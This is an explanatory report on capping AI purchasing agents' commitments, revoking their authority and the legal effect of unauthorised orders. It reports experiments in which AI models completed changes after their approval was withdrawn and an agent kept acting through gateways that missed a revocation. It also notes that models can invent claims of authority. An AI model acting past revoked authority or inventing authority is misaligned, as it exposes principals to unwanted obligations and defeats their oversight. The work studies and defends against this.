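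Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, from public reports about 21 software projects for building agents. Khan searched specifically for overruns, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. The cases involve bills for using AI models, not signed contracts.

Eleven of the cases involve several sub-agents drawing on one budget at once. Each checks the balance, finds enough money and spends it before the others' spending registers. When Khan reproduced this error in a test, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent with any of three properly protected budgets.

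Khan's tool lets an agent hand over a budget but not copy it. A programmer who tries to use the same budget twice gets an error before the program can run. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well, so the tool mainly protects against programming mistakes when several agents share a budget.

Khan's standard method reserved enough money for the worst case, which was four to six times what the agents went on to spend. Asking the AI provider to count the tokens in advance almost eliminated the excess but added one to two seconds to each request.

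A purchasing agent can usually tell how much money to reserve, because a fixed-price contract states its maximum cost. A contract charged by usage may not state a maximum, and then the agent has no safe amount to reserve. Khan found the same difficulty with AI models that reason at length before answering, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output does not cover.

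### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The most expensive example of a missing total limit involved ordinary trading software rather than an AI agent. On August 1, 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the incident in a 2013 order against the firm.

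The program split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. One of its old functions was supposed to count the shares bought or sold and stop once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 and moved the counting code in 2005, without testing whether the function still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. When trading opened on August 1, instructions meant for the new software activated the old function on the eighth server, and it kept sending child orders without registering that the parent orders were complete.

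In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would have done little. Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it, because they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

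Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not display the limits or raise an alarm when an account exceeded them.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of stocks it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about 7 percent of their combined value. The SEC also fined it $12 million.

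This was the SEC's first case under its 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to set limits on total financial exposure, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that brokers should measure exposure by the orders they send rather than the trades they complete, because fast trading can create large exposures before anyone has confirmed the results. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can sign contracts faster than its principal receives the bills.

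### What a limit has to count

To cap obligations, a principal needs a stock limit, which has to count a contract from the moment the agent offers to sign it until the principal no longer owes anything under it. The purchasing agent's contract would register as $1,200 at first, $1,100 after the first instalment and nothing after the last. If its exit cost were always $100, it could register as $100 throughout. (Proof-carrying contracts, which the discussion of escrow covers, also have a budget that counts commitments.)

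A bank or card issuer usually cannot enforce such a limit, because it sees only a $100 payment. The check has to happen where the agent signs, in software that can read the length of the contract and the cost of leaving it. That software also has to keep one total across all of the principal's agents, cards and currencies, and carry it over when a mandate expires or the principal issues a new one. Otherwise an agent could start again from zero while the old contracts are still running.

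A cruder option for principals who cannot build this is to give the agent a prefunded card, forbid it to sign anything that involves later payments, and let it deal only with sellers who charge the full price up front. The agent would have to turn down most suppliers who bill monthly, including all 360 in the example, but the card balance would cap what the principal could lose on the agent's purchases, as long as the agent kept to sellers who charge up front.

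## What can still go through after authority is revoked?

After a principal revokes an agent's authority, requests the agent has already sent can still take effect, and systems that have not yet applied the revocation can still accept new ones.

### A hotel payment that outlives its agent

Nandi and colleagues deal with requests already sent. Their design, TrustBound, is a payment service between a company's agents and its payment provider. In their example, a travel business's agent requests a $200 hotel payment. TrustBound approves the payment and sends it on, but no reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be in the provider's queue, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost.

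Suppose an action is still in the queue when the agent is paused, and the provider completes it ten minutes later. The four claims that TrustBound separates then become true at different times.

| Claim | Meaning | When it becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Admission closed | The service accepts no new payments | When the business blocks new payments |
| Exposure covered | The business has reserved enough for every payment that could still happen | Before the payment leaves, if the business reserves $200 for it |
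| Execution stopped | No further payment can happen | When the provider completes the hotel payment |
| Exactly closed | No further payment can happen, and the business knows which ones did | When the provider confirms the outcome |

TrustBound has three rules for getting to exact closure:

1. **Record before granting.** The service enters each payment in a permanent journal before giving it permission to go ahead.
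2. **Fence new admissions.** When the business wants to close its books, the service stops adding entries and granting permissions. This fence does not cancel permissions it has already granted.
3. **Discharge and reconcile.** For each entry, the service establishes that the payment has happened or that the provider has irreversibly cancelled it, and records which. A timeout or a request to cancel is not enough.

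Nandi and colleagues prove what these rules guarantee. Let J be the payments in the journal, R the payments that still have permission to happen, and E the payments that have happened. If the fence is up at time *s*, then at any later time *t*:

**J(t) = J(s) and R(t) ∪ E(t) ⊆ J(s)**

In words, the journal no longer changes, and it includes every payment that has happened or still could. If none of the payments in the journal still has permission at time *s*, then also:

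**R(t) = ∅ and E(t) = E(s)**

This means no payment can happen from then on. Truthful reports from the provider then show exactly which payments in the journal went through.

The proof is short. A payment needs permission, and permission needs a journal entry, so no payment can happen outside the journal. Once the fence is in place, the service grants no more permissions, so the remaining ones can only run out. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nandi's team removed eight of its premises one at a time, and the proof failed Lean's check each time.

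A business has to meet five conditions for the theorem to apply:

- The agent can only submit requests, and cannot reach the service's keys or journal.
- Every route by which a payment could happen goes through the service.
- The service records payments before granting permission, the fence blocks both steps, and a crash cannot undo what the service has recorded.
- The provider reports outcomes truthfully, and a payment that it reports as finished or cancelled cannot happen later.
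- Whoever closes the books receives the real journal and truthful outcomes.

Nandi and colleagues also built the service and tested it against a simulated provider. For one payment, they tried all 24 orders of granting permission, raising the fence, sending the payment and observing the outcome, and another 120 orders that included a cancellation. They ran each order with a normal reply, a lost reply, and a payment that the service prepared but never sent. They then repeated every run, reopening the databases after each step, for a total of (24 + 120) × 3 × 2 = 864 schedules. The service resolved 768 of them. In the other 96, a payment was still permitted, and the service correctly kept the books open.

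Another test used simple scripts in place of agents. A script that kept retrying sent 20 requests across eight cases and resolved none of them. A script that asked the service to check with the provider sent eight requests and resolved six cases, while in the other two the payment stayed pending at the provider. After a cut-off, a principal should therefore ask the provider what happened rather than resend the request. Retrying did no harm in this test only because the service refuses to send the same payment twice.

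None of these tests moved real money. An earlier prototype sent nine requests to the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, but the program standing in for the agent could have read the service's key, so the prototype didn't meet the condition about keys.

The most important condition is that every route goes through the service, because no audit of the journal can make up for a route that bypasses it. Nandi and colleagues ran a simulation twice, adding a payment that bypassed the service in one run. The service's readings of the payments it had recorded were identical in both runs, although 300 cents left the account in the run with the added payment and 200 in the other.

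Signed reports would not help either, because a signature shows who made a report but not what it leaves out. The principal has to prevent such payments by making sure the agent has no second card or key.

### A revocation that arrives but takes no effect

TrustBound's fence works because a single service controls every payment. A company may instead have many gateways, which are programs that check an agent's authority before passing its requests to a tool. If each gateway keeps its own copy of that authority, a revocation has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

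- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender queues a notice.
- **C2:** A receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway blocks the agent and confirms that it has done so.
- **C5:** None of the agent's later actions takes effect during a set observation period.

A report of success at C2 or C3 can be wrong. Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on 16 rented Amazon servers, with two receivers that each passed revocation notices to four gateways. They cut one receiver off from its gateways and then revoked the agent's authority through Keycloak, an open-source login server. The isolated receiver acknowledged and stored the notice but could not pass it on. In each of 30 rounds, its four gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them, each of which changed a file or a database. The other four gateways refused all 113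 of theirs. A second set of servers gave identical results.

The team then replaced its own gateway checks with two copies of Open Policy Agent, an independently maintained program for enforcing access rules. The copy that missed the update allowed all 112 of its calls, and the other refused all 113. The fault therefore does not depend on how the team wrote its gateways.

The researchers used real software but deliberately constructed the fault. About half the calls got through because of how they had assigned calls to gateways, so that figure does not measure how often revocations fail in practice.

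The sender cannot detect the fault from its own records, because they look the same whether or not the gateways received the notice. Liu and colleagues used eight test cases to compare ways of deciding whether a revocation was complete. The revocation was complete in only one of them. Treating a stored notice as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Waiting for confirmation from every gateway gave the wrong answer in five, including three in which the agent's actions had already got through.

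In another test, a live agent built on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own next steps after the revocation. When the gateways had applied the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the gateways had missed the revocation, the agent made 344 calls, which all went through and produced 145 changes.

### How long revocation takes on a live service

Aikido Security measured how long Google API keys keep working after they are deleted, with the service operating normally. These keys let programs use services such as Maps and Gemini. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until requests had failed for several minutes. They repeated the test for a total of ten trials over two days. The median delay was about 16 minutes,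 and PPC Land gives a range from just under 8 minutes to nearly 23.

The keys did not stop working all at once. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5 percent in another. A principal who tests a deleted key once and gets a refusal therefore can't conclude that the key has stopped working.

Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner. Aikido Security measured about one minute for a newer kind of Gemini key and about five seconds for service account keys, which identify a program instead of a person.

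The delay also depends on how the principal withdraws access. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer. Changes to group membership take several minutes and potentially hours, and removing someone is generally slower than adding them, according to the same document. A principal who gives an agent access through a group may therefore need longer to cut it off.

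### What the delay adds to the bill

Suppose the purchasing agent malfunctions and signs a $1,200 contract every minute, and its revocation takes six hours to reach every system. The agent could sign another 360 contracts, which adds $432,000 to what the principal owes. That is twice the $216,000 outstanding on its ordinary contracts. (As before, this assumes that the late contracts bind the principal.)

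A limit of five contracts in any rolling 24 hours would reduce the $432,000 to $6,000. A limit of five per calendar day is weaker, because the agent could sign five contracts just before midnight and five just after, for a total of $12,000.

The table applies the delays at Google to the purchasing agent, as if its signing credential behaved in the same way.

| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Added with no limit | Added with five per rolling day |
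|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Service account key | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 7 minutes | Slow change to an access policy | $8,400 | $6,000 |
| 23 minutes | Deleted API key, longest trial | $27,600 | $6,000 |
| 6 hours | Assumption | $432,000 | $6,000 |

All the systems that can sign for the principal have to share one count of the contracts signed. If eight gateways each allowed five contracts a day, the agent could sign 40 in a day and add $48,000 in commitments. A rolling limit also lets the agent sign more contracts after a day, so if revocation took 30 hours, ten contracts could go through even with a shared count.

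### Credentials that run out by count

A credential that runs out after a fixed number of actions, like the five-signature one described earlier, does not have this problem. In Parakhin's proof, a credential allows *n* actions before the agent has to renew it, and the agent has used *k* of them when the principal revokes its authority. The agent can then take at most *n* − *k* more actions, because the issuer will refuse to renew the credential.

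The purchasing agent normally signs one contract a day, so it would need to renew a five-signature credential every five days. The principal could even require a new credential for each contract, which would reduce the most the agent could add after a revocation from $6,000 to $1,200.

Frequent renewal adds more work for a fast agent. Parakhin estimates that if renewing takes as long as one action, a limit of 50 actions adds 2 percent to the work and a limit of 10 adds 10 percent. The guarantee also depends on the issuer acting on the revocation immediately. An issuer using out-of-date records could go on renewing the credential.

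A limit on the number of actions can let through as many actions as a time limit. Parakhin simulated a bank with ten fairly slow agents that passed authority down a chain. Sending the revocation out directly let through about 15 actions on average, expiry after 120 time steps let through 30, and a limit of 60 actions let through 32. A slow agent can take a long time to use up a credential that limits only the number of actions. For the purchasing agent, a credential that expired after five signatures or one week, whichever came first, would limit both how many late contracts the agent could sign and how long it could go on signing them.

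The principal still has to cap the size of each contract, because a compromised agent could use its last five signatures on the largest contracts it could find.

### Checking authority at the last possible moment

A service can avoid the delay by checking the current approval and making the change as one indivisible operation, so that no revocation can take effect between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation.

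The check has to find one complete, current approval for the exact action. Suppose a purchasing agent holds a valid approval for a supplier's old quote and a revoked approval for the new one. Software that checked separately for "a valid approval" and "an approval of the current quote" would find both, although no valid approval covers the new quote. Santos-Grueiro proves in Lean that checking each approval as a whole prevents this mix-up, provided the approval records are honest and every action goes through the check.

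Santos-Grueiro also tested whether AI models would stop by themselves. The models' instructions allowed them to make a change only while their approval and the facts behind it still held. During each task, somebody withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. When the models were not told, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 and Gemma 4 31B in 34. Telling them reduced these figures to 1, 0 and 10. With the commit-time check, no unauthorised change went through, as the design guarantees. The test used local services, not commercial ones.

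In a set of coding tasks, three of the models tried to publish software after someone had revoked their approval without telling them. All 12 attempts succeeded when the release service did not check the approval, and none did when it checked at the moment of publication. In 11 of the 12 blocked runs, the agent then published to a staging area, which its instructions named as a fallback and which it had separate permission to use. A principal who withdraws one approval should expect the agent to use any others it still has.

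Approvals and purchases are often handled by different systems. For example, a company may keep the approvals while a hotel takes the bookings. For these cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permit that names the exact action and soon expires. A permit issued before a revocation can still work afterward. If it lasts 60 seconds and each system's clock is accurate to within one second, the action could take effect up to 62 seconds after the permit was issued. Few ordinary sellers are likely to check such permits, so the principal will usually be able to stop an order only until its own software sends it.

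Work that an agent prepared under an old approval may still be useful. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes a service that rejects such work and has the agent redo it using current information. In a test where every action had to pass through the service, 18 authorised commands produced 18 outside effects.

It is easy to treat a revocation as complete too early. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined Kafka, a program that stores streams of messages across several servers. The initial analysis treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it. But when Santos-Grueiro paused a request that had already passed the permission check, the request still wrote its data after all the servers had applied the revocation.

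Santos-Grueiro fixed this with a gate that blocks new uses of the revoked permission and reports completion only when earlier requests have finished. In a test deployment, the gate closed the gap for the type of write studied without blocking unrelated requests. NATS, another messaging program, can similarly report that no messages are waiting while work it has already handed out can still send more. Likewise, an order may still be on its way to a supplier when the order queue is empty.

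### Delegates and messages between systems

An agent may also have passed its authority on to others. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan. Finding every such delegate is harder than disabling one credential.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a certificate that no delegate, queue or provider can still use a revoked grant to start anything new. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, the "root" being the original grant of authority. Getting the certificate takes four steps:

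1. A central ledger retires the grant, so that nobody can issue or pass on new authority under it. It also fixes the list of systems that the grant could have reached.
2. Each system that can carry out an action puts up a fence, which rejects later attempts under the old grant.
3. Each system gives a receipt for every action that it accepted before its fence went up and that was still open when the ledger retired the grant or arrived afterwards.
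4. The software matches every message sent between systems with a record of what happened to it.

Matching messages is necessary because two systems can both have empty queues while a message is travelling between them.

The method also allows for delegates that hold authority from more than one source. Suppose two departments share a purchasing assistant and one withdraws its grant. Shutting the assistant down would also stop the other department's work. Zhu and Wang let a task continue if another current grant is sufficient by itself, but the system has to approve the task again under that grant, not just relabel it.

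The verdict is "quiescent" if nothing can still use the grant, "not quiescent" if something can, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent", however long the principal waits.

Zhu and Wang prove that the certificate is sound under certain assumptions, including that the list of systems is complete. They also ran 17 test cases on local software with no outside providers. In the two cases that relied on cancelling the task, the worker program acknowledged the cancellation, but its late action still went through. Retiring the grant without a fence did not stop the action either. When the test retired the grant and also used a fence, the fence rejected the action.

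An ordinary hotel or office supplier may not offer a way to block an order or check whether it is final. The verdict would then be "indeterminate", and the principal would have to keep the order's full price reserved until the supplier replied.

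## When is the principal bound by a deal the agent had no authority to make?

Some unauthorised orders will get past the technical barriers. Whether the principal has to honour them depends largely on what the counterparty knew. A supplier with good reason to believe that the agent was authorised to place an order can usually hold the principal to it, even if the order broke a limit or followed a revocation that the supplier had not heard about.

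### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American statement of the rules. It is not a statute, but US courts often follow it. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

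Suppose the purchasing agent may sign contracts worth up to $1,200, and its principal has told nobody outside the company about this limit. The agent orders a service at $400 a month for 12 months, or $4,800. It has no actual authority to place this order, but the principal gave it a company account with the supplier and has paid for its earlier orders. If the supplier reasonably concludes from this that the agent may place the new order too, the principal owes $4,800.

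*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Indian Contract Act contains the same doctrine. In one of the Act's examples, an owner sends goods to an agent to sell and sets a minimum price. A buyer unaware of the minimum agrees to buy the goods for less, and the owner is bound by the sale.

Online, the strongest sign of an agent's authority is often the user's account. *Delegating to Machines* suggests that a merchant could reasonably trust an order because it came through the user's authenticated account, but leaves open how far the agent's authority would extend. A login shows that the principal gave the agent access, but not how much the agent may spend. According to FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, it is also unsettled who pays when an agent exceeds its authorisation.

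An agent cannot create apparent authority by itself. If it tells a supplier that its principal has approved orders of up to $50,000, but the principal has done nothing to suggest this, the supplier's belief comes only from the agent. This rule matters for language models because they can invent such statements.

A principal cannot make a private limit more effective by staying hidden. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party who knew of the principal would reasonably have expected the agent to have.

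### When the supplier has not heard about the revocation

Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a revocation ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. But under section 3.11, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority", which lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised.

An English court reached a similar result in *Drew v Nunn* (1879), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites. A man had presented another person to a trader as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The trader had no notice of this, and the court held that the man was bound by the agent's later dealings with the trader. A principal that deliberately revokes an AI agent's authority has less excuse, because it can warn its suppliers.

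The test applies to each counterparty separately. If the principal tells 40 suppliers that it has revoked the agent's authority but forgets one, the agent may still be able to bind the principal to a deal with that supplier.

Disabling a credential helps only if it stops the agent's orders from reaching suppliers or if suppliers check the credential. Suppose the purchasing agent can also order by email, through a mailbox that the revocation did not cover. For those orders, the revocation delay lasts until the last supplier has notice. If the agent could email 20 orders an hour and suppliers heard about the revocation only after 24 hours, there could be 480 late contracts worth $576,000, compared with five worth $6,000 in the earlier calculation. A supplier that received dozens of orders in a day from a customer that normally places one might struggle to show that its belief in the agent's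 authority was reasonable, but the agent could spread its orders across many suppliers.

A principal that finds a revoked agent still placing orders should warn suppliers quickly, because under section 2.05 even someone who never presented the agent as authorised can become liable. This can happen if they know that others wrongly believe the agent is authorised and may act on that belief, but take no reasonable steps to correct it.

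### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

It is doubtful whether any of this applies to software, because software falls outside the Restatement's definition of agency. Its definition of apparent authority is slightly wider, covering "an agent or other actor", but it is unclear whether a program counts as an actor.

Part of agency law also makes little sense for software. A human agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care, and the principal can sue an agent who breaches them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an AI agent cannot owe anything, so someone else, such as the business that deploys it, has to take on those duties. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews several scholars' proposals to modify agency law, partly for this reason. Lior, for example, proposes recognising computer programs as agents.

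The main alternative is to treat the AI agent as a tool. The $4,800 order is then the principal's own act, much as if an employee had typed the wrong number into an order form, so the agent's authority is irrelevant.

If the supplier did not know about the limit, the principal usually owes $4,800 under both approaches. The approaches differ if the supplier did know. Under agency law, there would be no apparent authority, because the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent was authorised. If the agent is treated as a tool, the principal has to argue that the order was a mistake and that the supplier knew or should have known this.

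No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a contract made by an AI agent binds a principal that had forbidden it. The nearest American ruling came on August 4, 2026, when a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, where it shops for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win under laws against unauthorised computer access, because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". This fits with treating the agent as a tool, but the court was not applying contract law. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that retailers can still bring contract claims and enforce their websites' terms.

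In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim for compensation that a chatbot had promised a user. According to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the court reasoned that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as an agent or representative, and that the promise did not express the provider's intent. Neither side appealed. The chatbot had been answering questions about a university, whereas a company that gives an agent a purchasing account has done much more to make suppliers rely on it. (Other courts have held businesses responsible for what their chatbots told customers, as a German court did in a case described in DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).)

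*Law at the Speed of AI* describes *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about automated cryptocurrency trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the company that deployed the algorithm to the consequences of the algorithm's actions, whether or not any human had authorised or foreseen the particular trades. A dissenting judge thought it was a fiction to attribute a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it acts. Attributing intention this way is harder to justify when an agent chooses its own purchases.

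### Statutes for automated contracts

Legislation can deal with automated contracts without settling whether software is an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, lets "electronic agents", its term for computer programs and other automated means, form contracts even if no human is aware of what they are doing. Under UETA, the principal could not escape the $4,800 order merely because nobody at the company had seen it. But the act does not settle whether an order binds a principal that had prohibited it.

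The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) goes further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. Three articles bear on unauthorised orders:

- **Article 5** prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed what the automated system did.
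- **Article 7** identifies whose act it was. The parties can agree on a procedure for this. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Article 8**, which is optional, prevents a counterparty from relying on an automated act if two conditions hold. The party behind the act could not reasonably have expected it, and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

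The guide suggests identifying the user under article 7 by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. The user need not have known about the particular act. For the $4,800 order, all three factors point to the principal. After a revocation, the principal could argue that it was no longer using the agent, but it would still have deployed the agent and might still receive the service.

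Article 7 does not replace agency law, and it leaves the consequences of an act to other rules, such as those on mistake. Only Article 8 of the three could release the principal. If the $1,200 limit was private, the supplier probably had no reason to think that a $4,800 order was unexpected, so the principal remains bound. If the supplier knew the limit, the second condition is probably met, but the first must be met too. The guide treats the first condition as an objective test that takes account of the type of transaction and the parties' past dealings.

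The first condition may become harder to meet as reports of misbehaving agents accumulate. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues, in discussing liability for harm, that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions affect what a deployer ought to foresee. A supplier could cite the same incidents to argue that the principal should have expected its agent to break a spending limit.

A principal also cannot assume that article 8 applies in every country that adopts the rest of the Model Law. UNCITRAL made the article optional because a country's existing law may already deal with unexpected acts, and a separate rule could interfere with that law.

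### One over-limit order under the draft model terms

Businesses can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses they can use. The European Law Institute (ELI), which develops proposals for European law, is preparing the clauses with UNCITRAL. The May 28, 2026 version is a working draft that the ELI has not adopted.

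Two businesses could include the clauses in a framework agreement covering their future orders, or a marketplace could put them in its rules. The clauses bind only those who agree to them. (They are not written for consumers, who may have a statutory right to withdraw from a purchase.)

Under the basic clause, each party bears the legal effects of what its own automated system does. The parties can add an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three alternative ways. Whether the $4,800 order counts as one can depend on where the principal recorded the $1,200 limit.

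| Definition of an unexpected outcome | If the framework agreement states the limit | If only the agent's settings contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A: outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| B: not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably qualifies | Doubtful |
| C: departs from parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Qualifies if the principal also put the limit in the settings | Probably qualifies |

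Definition C is the most favorable to a principal with a private limit. Suppliers have good reason to resist it, because they could lose a sale over a setting they couldn't see. Under Definition B, the kind of system matters, so a supplier could argue that mistakes are to be expected from an agent known to make them.

Suppose the framework agreement states the $1,200 limit, the principal has entered it correctly in the agent's settings, and the parties have chosen definition A. The order is then an unexpected outcome, and the draft offers four options for what happens next.

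**Option A** releases the principal automatically. It owes nothing for the order, even if it never notices that the agent placed it.

**Option B** requires the principal to object promptly, after which both parties review the order. The principal is released only if the supplier agrees, and otherwise owes $4,800. This option replaces definition A with a test of whether the principal could reasonably have expected the order, given the purposes for which the contract allows the agent to be used.

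**Option C** releases the principal but requires it to notify the supplier promptly that it does not want to be bound. The principal can instead keep the order by giving prompt notice. The clause does not cover what happens if the principal does neither, so the two could argue over the $4,800.

Option D also releases the principal if it promptly gives notice that it does not want to be bound. Without that notice, the exception no longer applies and the principal owes $4,800.

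Option A is the best of the four for a principal that wants to be able to stop its agent cheaply. After a sudden shutdown, it could take days to find a bad order, and the draft does not define "promptly". A supplier would probably prefer Option B, which gives it a veto, or Option D, under which the order eventually becomes binding if the principal stays silent.

Another clause in the draft requires each party to make its system's settings match the limits in the contract. If the principal had forgotten to enter the $1,200 limit, Option A would still release it from the order, but the supplier could claim compensation for breach of this clause.

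The parties can also restrict which systems may place orders, for example by listing them in an annex. Suppose the principal upgrades the purchasing agent to a version that is not on the list, and this version places the $4,800 order. The draft has three alternative clauses for such cases. One leaves the order to the general law instead of the contract's terms. Another treats using the unlisted system as a breach of contract. The third makes the principal bear the order's legal effects and compensate the supplier for any losses. The third clause can also bar the principal from using the exception for unexpected outcomes, and the principal would then owe $4,800 even if the parties had chosen Option A.

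This third clause could cause trouble after an agent's authority is revoked. If the principal notified a supplier of the revocation by taking the agent off the list, but the agent kept ordering, the supplier could argue that the principal was using an unlisted system and had to accept the orders. The parties would do better to agree explicitly that orders placed after notice of revocation have no effect.

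### Publishing limits that suppliers have to check

A principal is usually in a much stronger position if the supplier knew the limit on the agent's authority. The principal should therefore state the limit somewhere the supplier has to look before accepting an order, such as the framework agreement or a signed document that the supplier's software reads, as AP2's mandates allow. A notice on the principal's website gives weaker protection, because a supplier may have had no reason to visit it.

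Suppliers can check an order against some limits by themselves, such as a maximum price of $1,200, a maximum term of 12 months or a list of permitted services. But they can't tell whether the order would take the principal past a $50,000 limit on total outstanding commitments, because they don't know what the agent has ordered elsewhere.

To enforce a stock limit against suppliers, the principal could publish a requirement that its own software confirm every order, instead of publishing the total. The software would confirm orders only while there was room under the limit. A supplier that accepted an unconfirmed order could then hardly claim to have relied reasonably on the agent.

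A published expiry date gives suppliers advance notice that the agent's authority will end. If suppliers have agreed that the authority lapses every Friday unless the principal renews it, they can't reasonably rely on unrenewed authority the following Monday, even if a revocation notice never reached them. The date does not protect the principal from orders placed before Friday, so the principal still has to send a notice when it revokes the authority early.

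If the principal means to authorise $1,200 but publishes a limit of $12,000, suppliers may be entitled to rely on the larger figure. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether a credential that overstates an agent's authority could create apparent authority.

### Machine-delivered notice

An agent that deals with many suppliers can place orders faster than its principal can notify them. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, proposes a system that would deliver the notices automatically. They call it the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). For a purchasing agent, it would work roughly as follows:

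1. The principal enters the agent in a registry that links it to an identified person or company. The public record does not show the name, but the registrar holds it.
2. The principal sets out what the agent may do in a legal document, with code for the parts that software can check, such as a price limit.
3. A checkpoint outside the agent, called a legal interlock, tests each order against these rules. The supplier has an interlock of its own, and both apply any rules that the two businesses have agreed on.
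4. When the principal revokes the agent's authority, its control software notifies the agent's interlock, which blocks further orders. The credentials of any sub-agents become invalid too. A shared network carries the revocation to suppliers' interlocks, and they refuse orders under the old credential.
5. The system records when the principal revoked the authority and when each interlock received the news.

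The contract between the principal and the supplier can provide that a revocation sent this way counts as notice from the moment the system records it. It can also require the supplier to check the agent's authority before each deal. A supplier that went ahead after a failed check would find it hard to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, as section 3.11 requires.

Some suppliers may still miss a revocation, for instance because they are offline and check the agent's credential against a stored copy of the registry's records. They might then keep accepting the credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour and the purchasing agent can sign 20 contracts an hour, it could still sign 20 contracts after the revocation, worth $24,000 in total. The parties have to settle in the contract who bears this loss. If they treat a revocation as notice from the time it is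 recorded, the supplier bears the loss and might demand a better price in return.

AULA depends on several things that do not yet exist. It needs a trustworthy registry operator, which Blycha and colleagues want to be independent of the companies that build agents. Suppliers have to install compatible checkpoints and agree to the contracts. The technical specification for presenting an agent's authority to a supplier is still to be written, and no results have been published from a simulation meant to measure how well the system reduces harm.

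The benefit also grows with the share of businesses that take part. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that new legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to anyone outside these contracts. The principal would still need to message a hotel that takes bookings by email and has never heard of the registry.

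## How much does escrow protect, and whom?

Escrow assures a seller that the buyer's money exists, and usually assures the buyer that the seller cannot take it without doing the work. It reduces what a principal owes after its agent is cut off only if the seller has also agreed to claim nothing beyond the deposit.

Suppose an agent hires a translator to translate a manual for $500 by 30 June. The agent deposits the $500 with an escrow holder, which may be a company or a program, and the translator can check that the money is there before starting. The two sides have agreed on a condition for releasing it, such as a reviewer's approval of the translation. The holder pays the translator if the reviewer approves the work and refunds the $500 if the reviewer rejects it. If the two sides dispute the verdict, the holder may have to keep the money until they settle or a court decides. If nobody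 has acted by an expiry date, say 31 July, the holder returns the money.

If the principal revokes the agent's authority on 10 June, the $500 stays in escrow and the translator can still earn it. The principal has already set the money aside, so they owe nothing more toward the price. But escrow does not protect the principal if the agent ordered a translation nobody needed.

### Card holds

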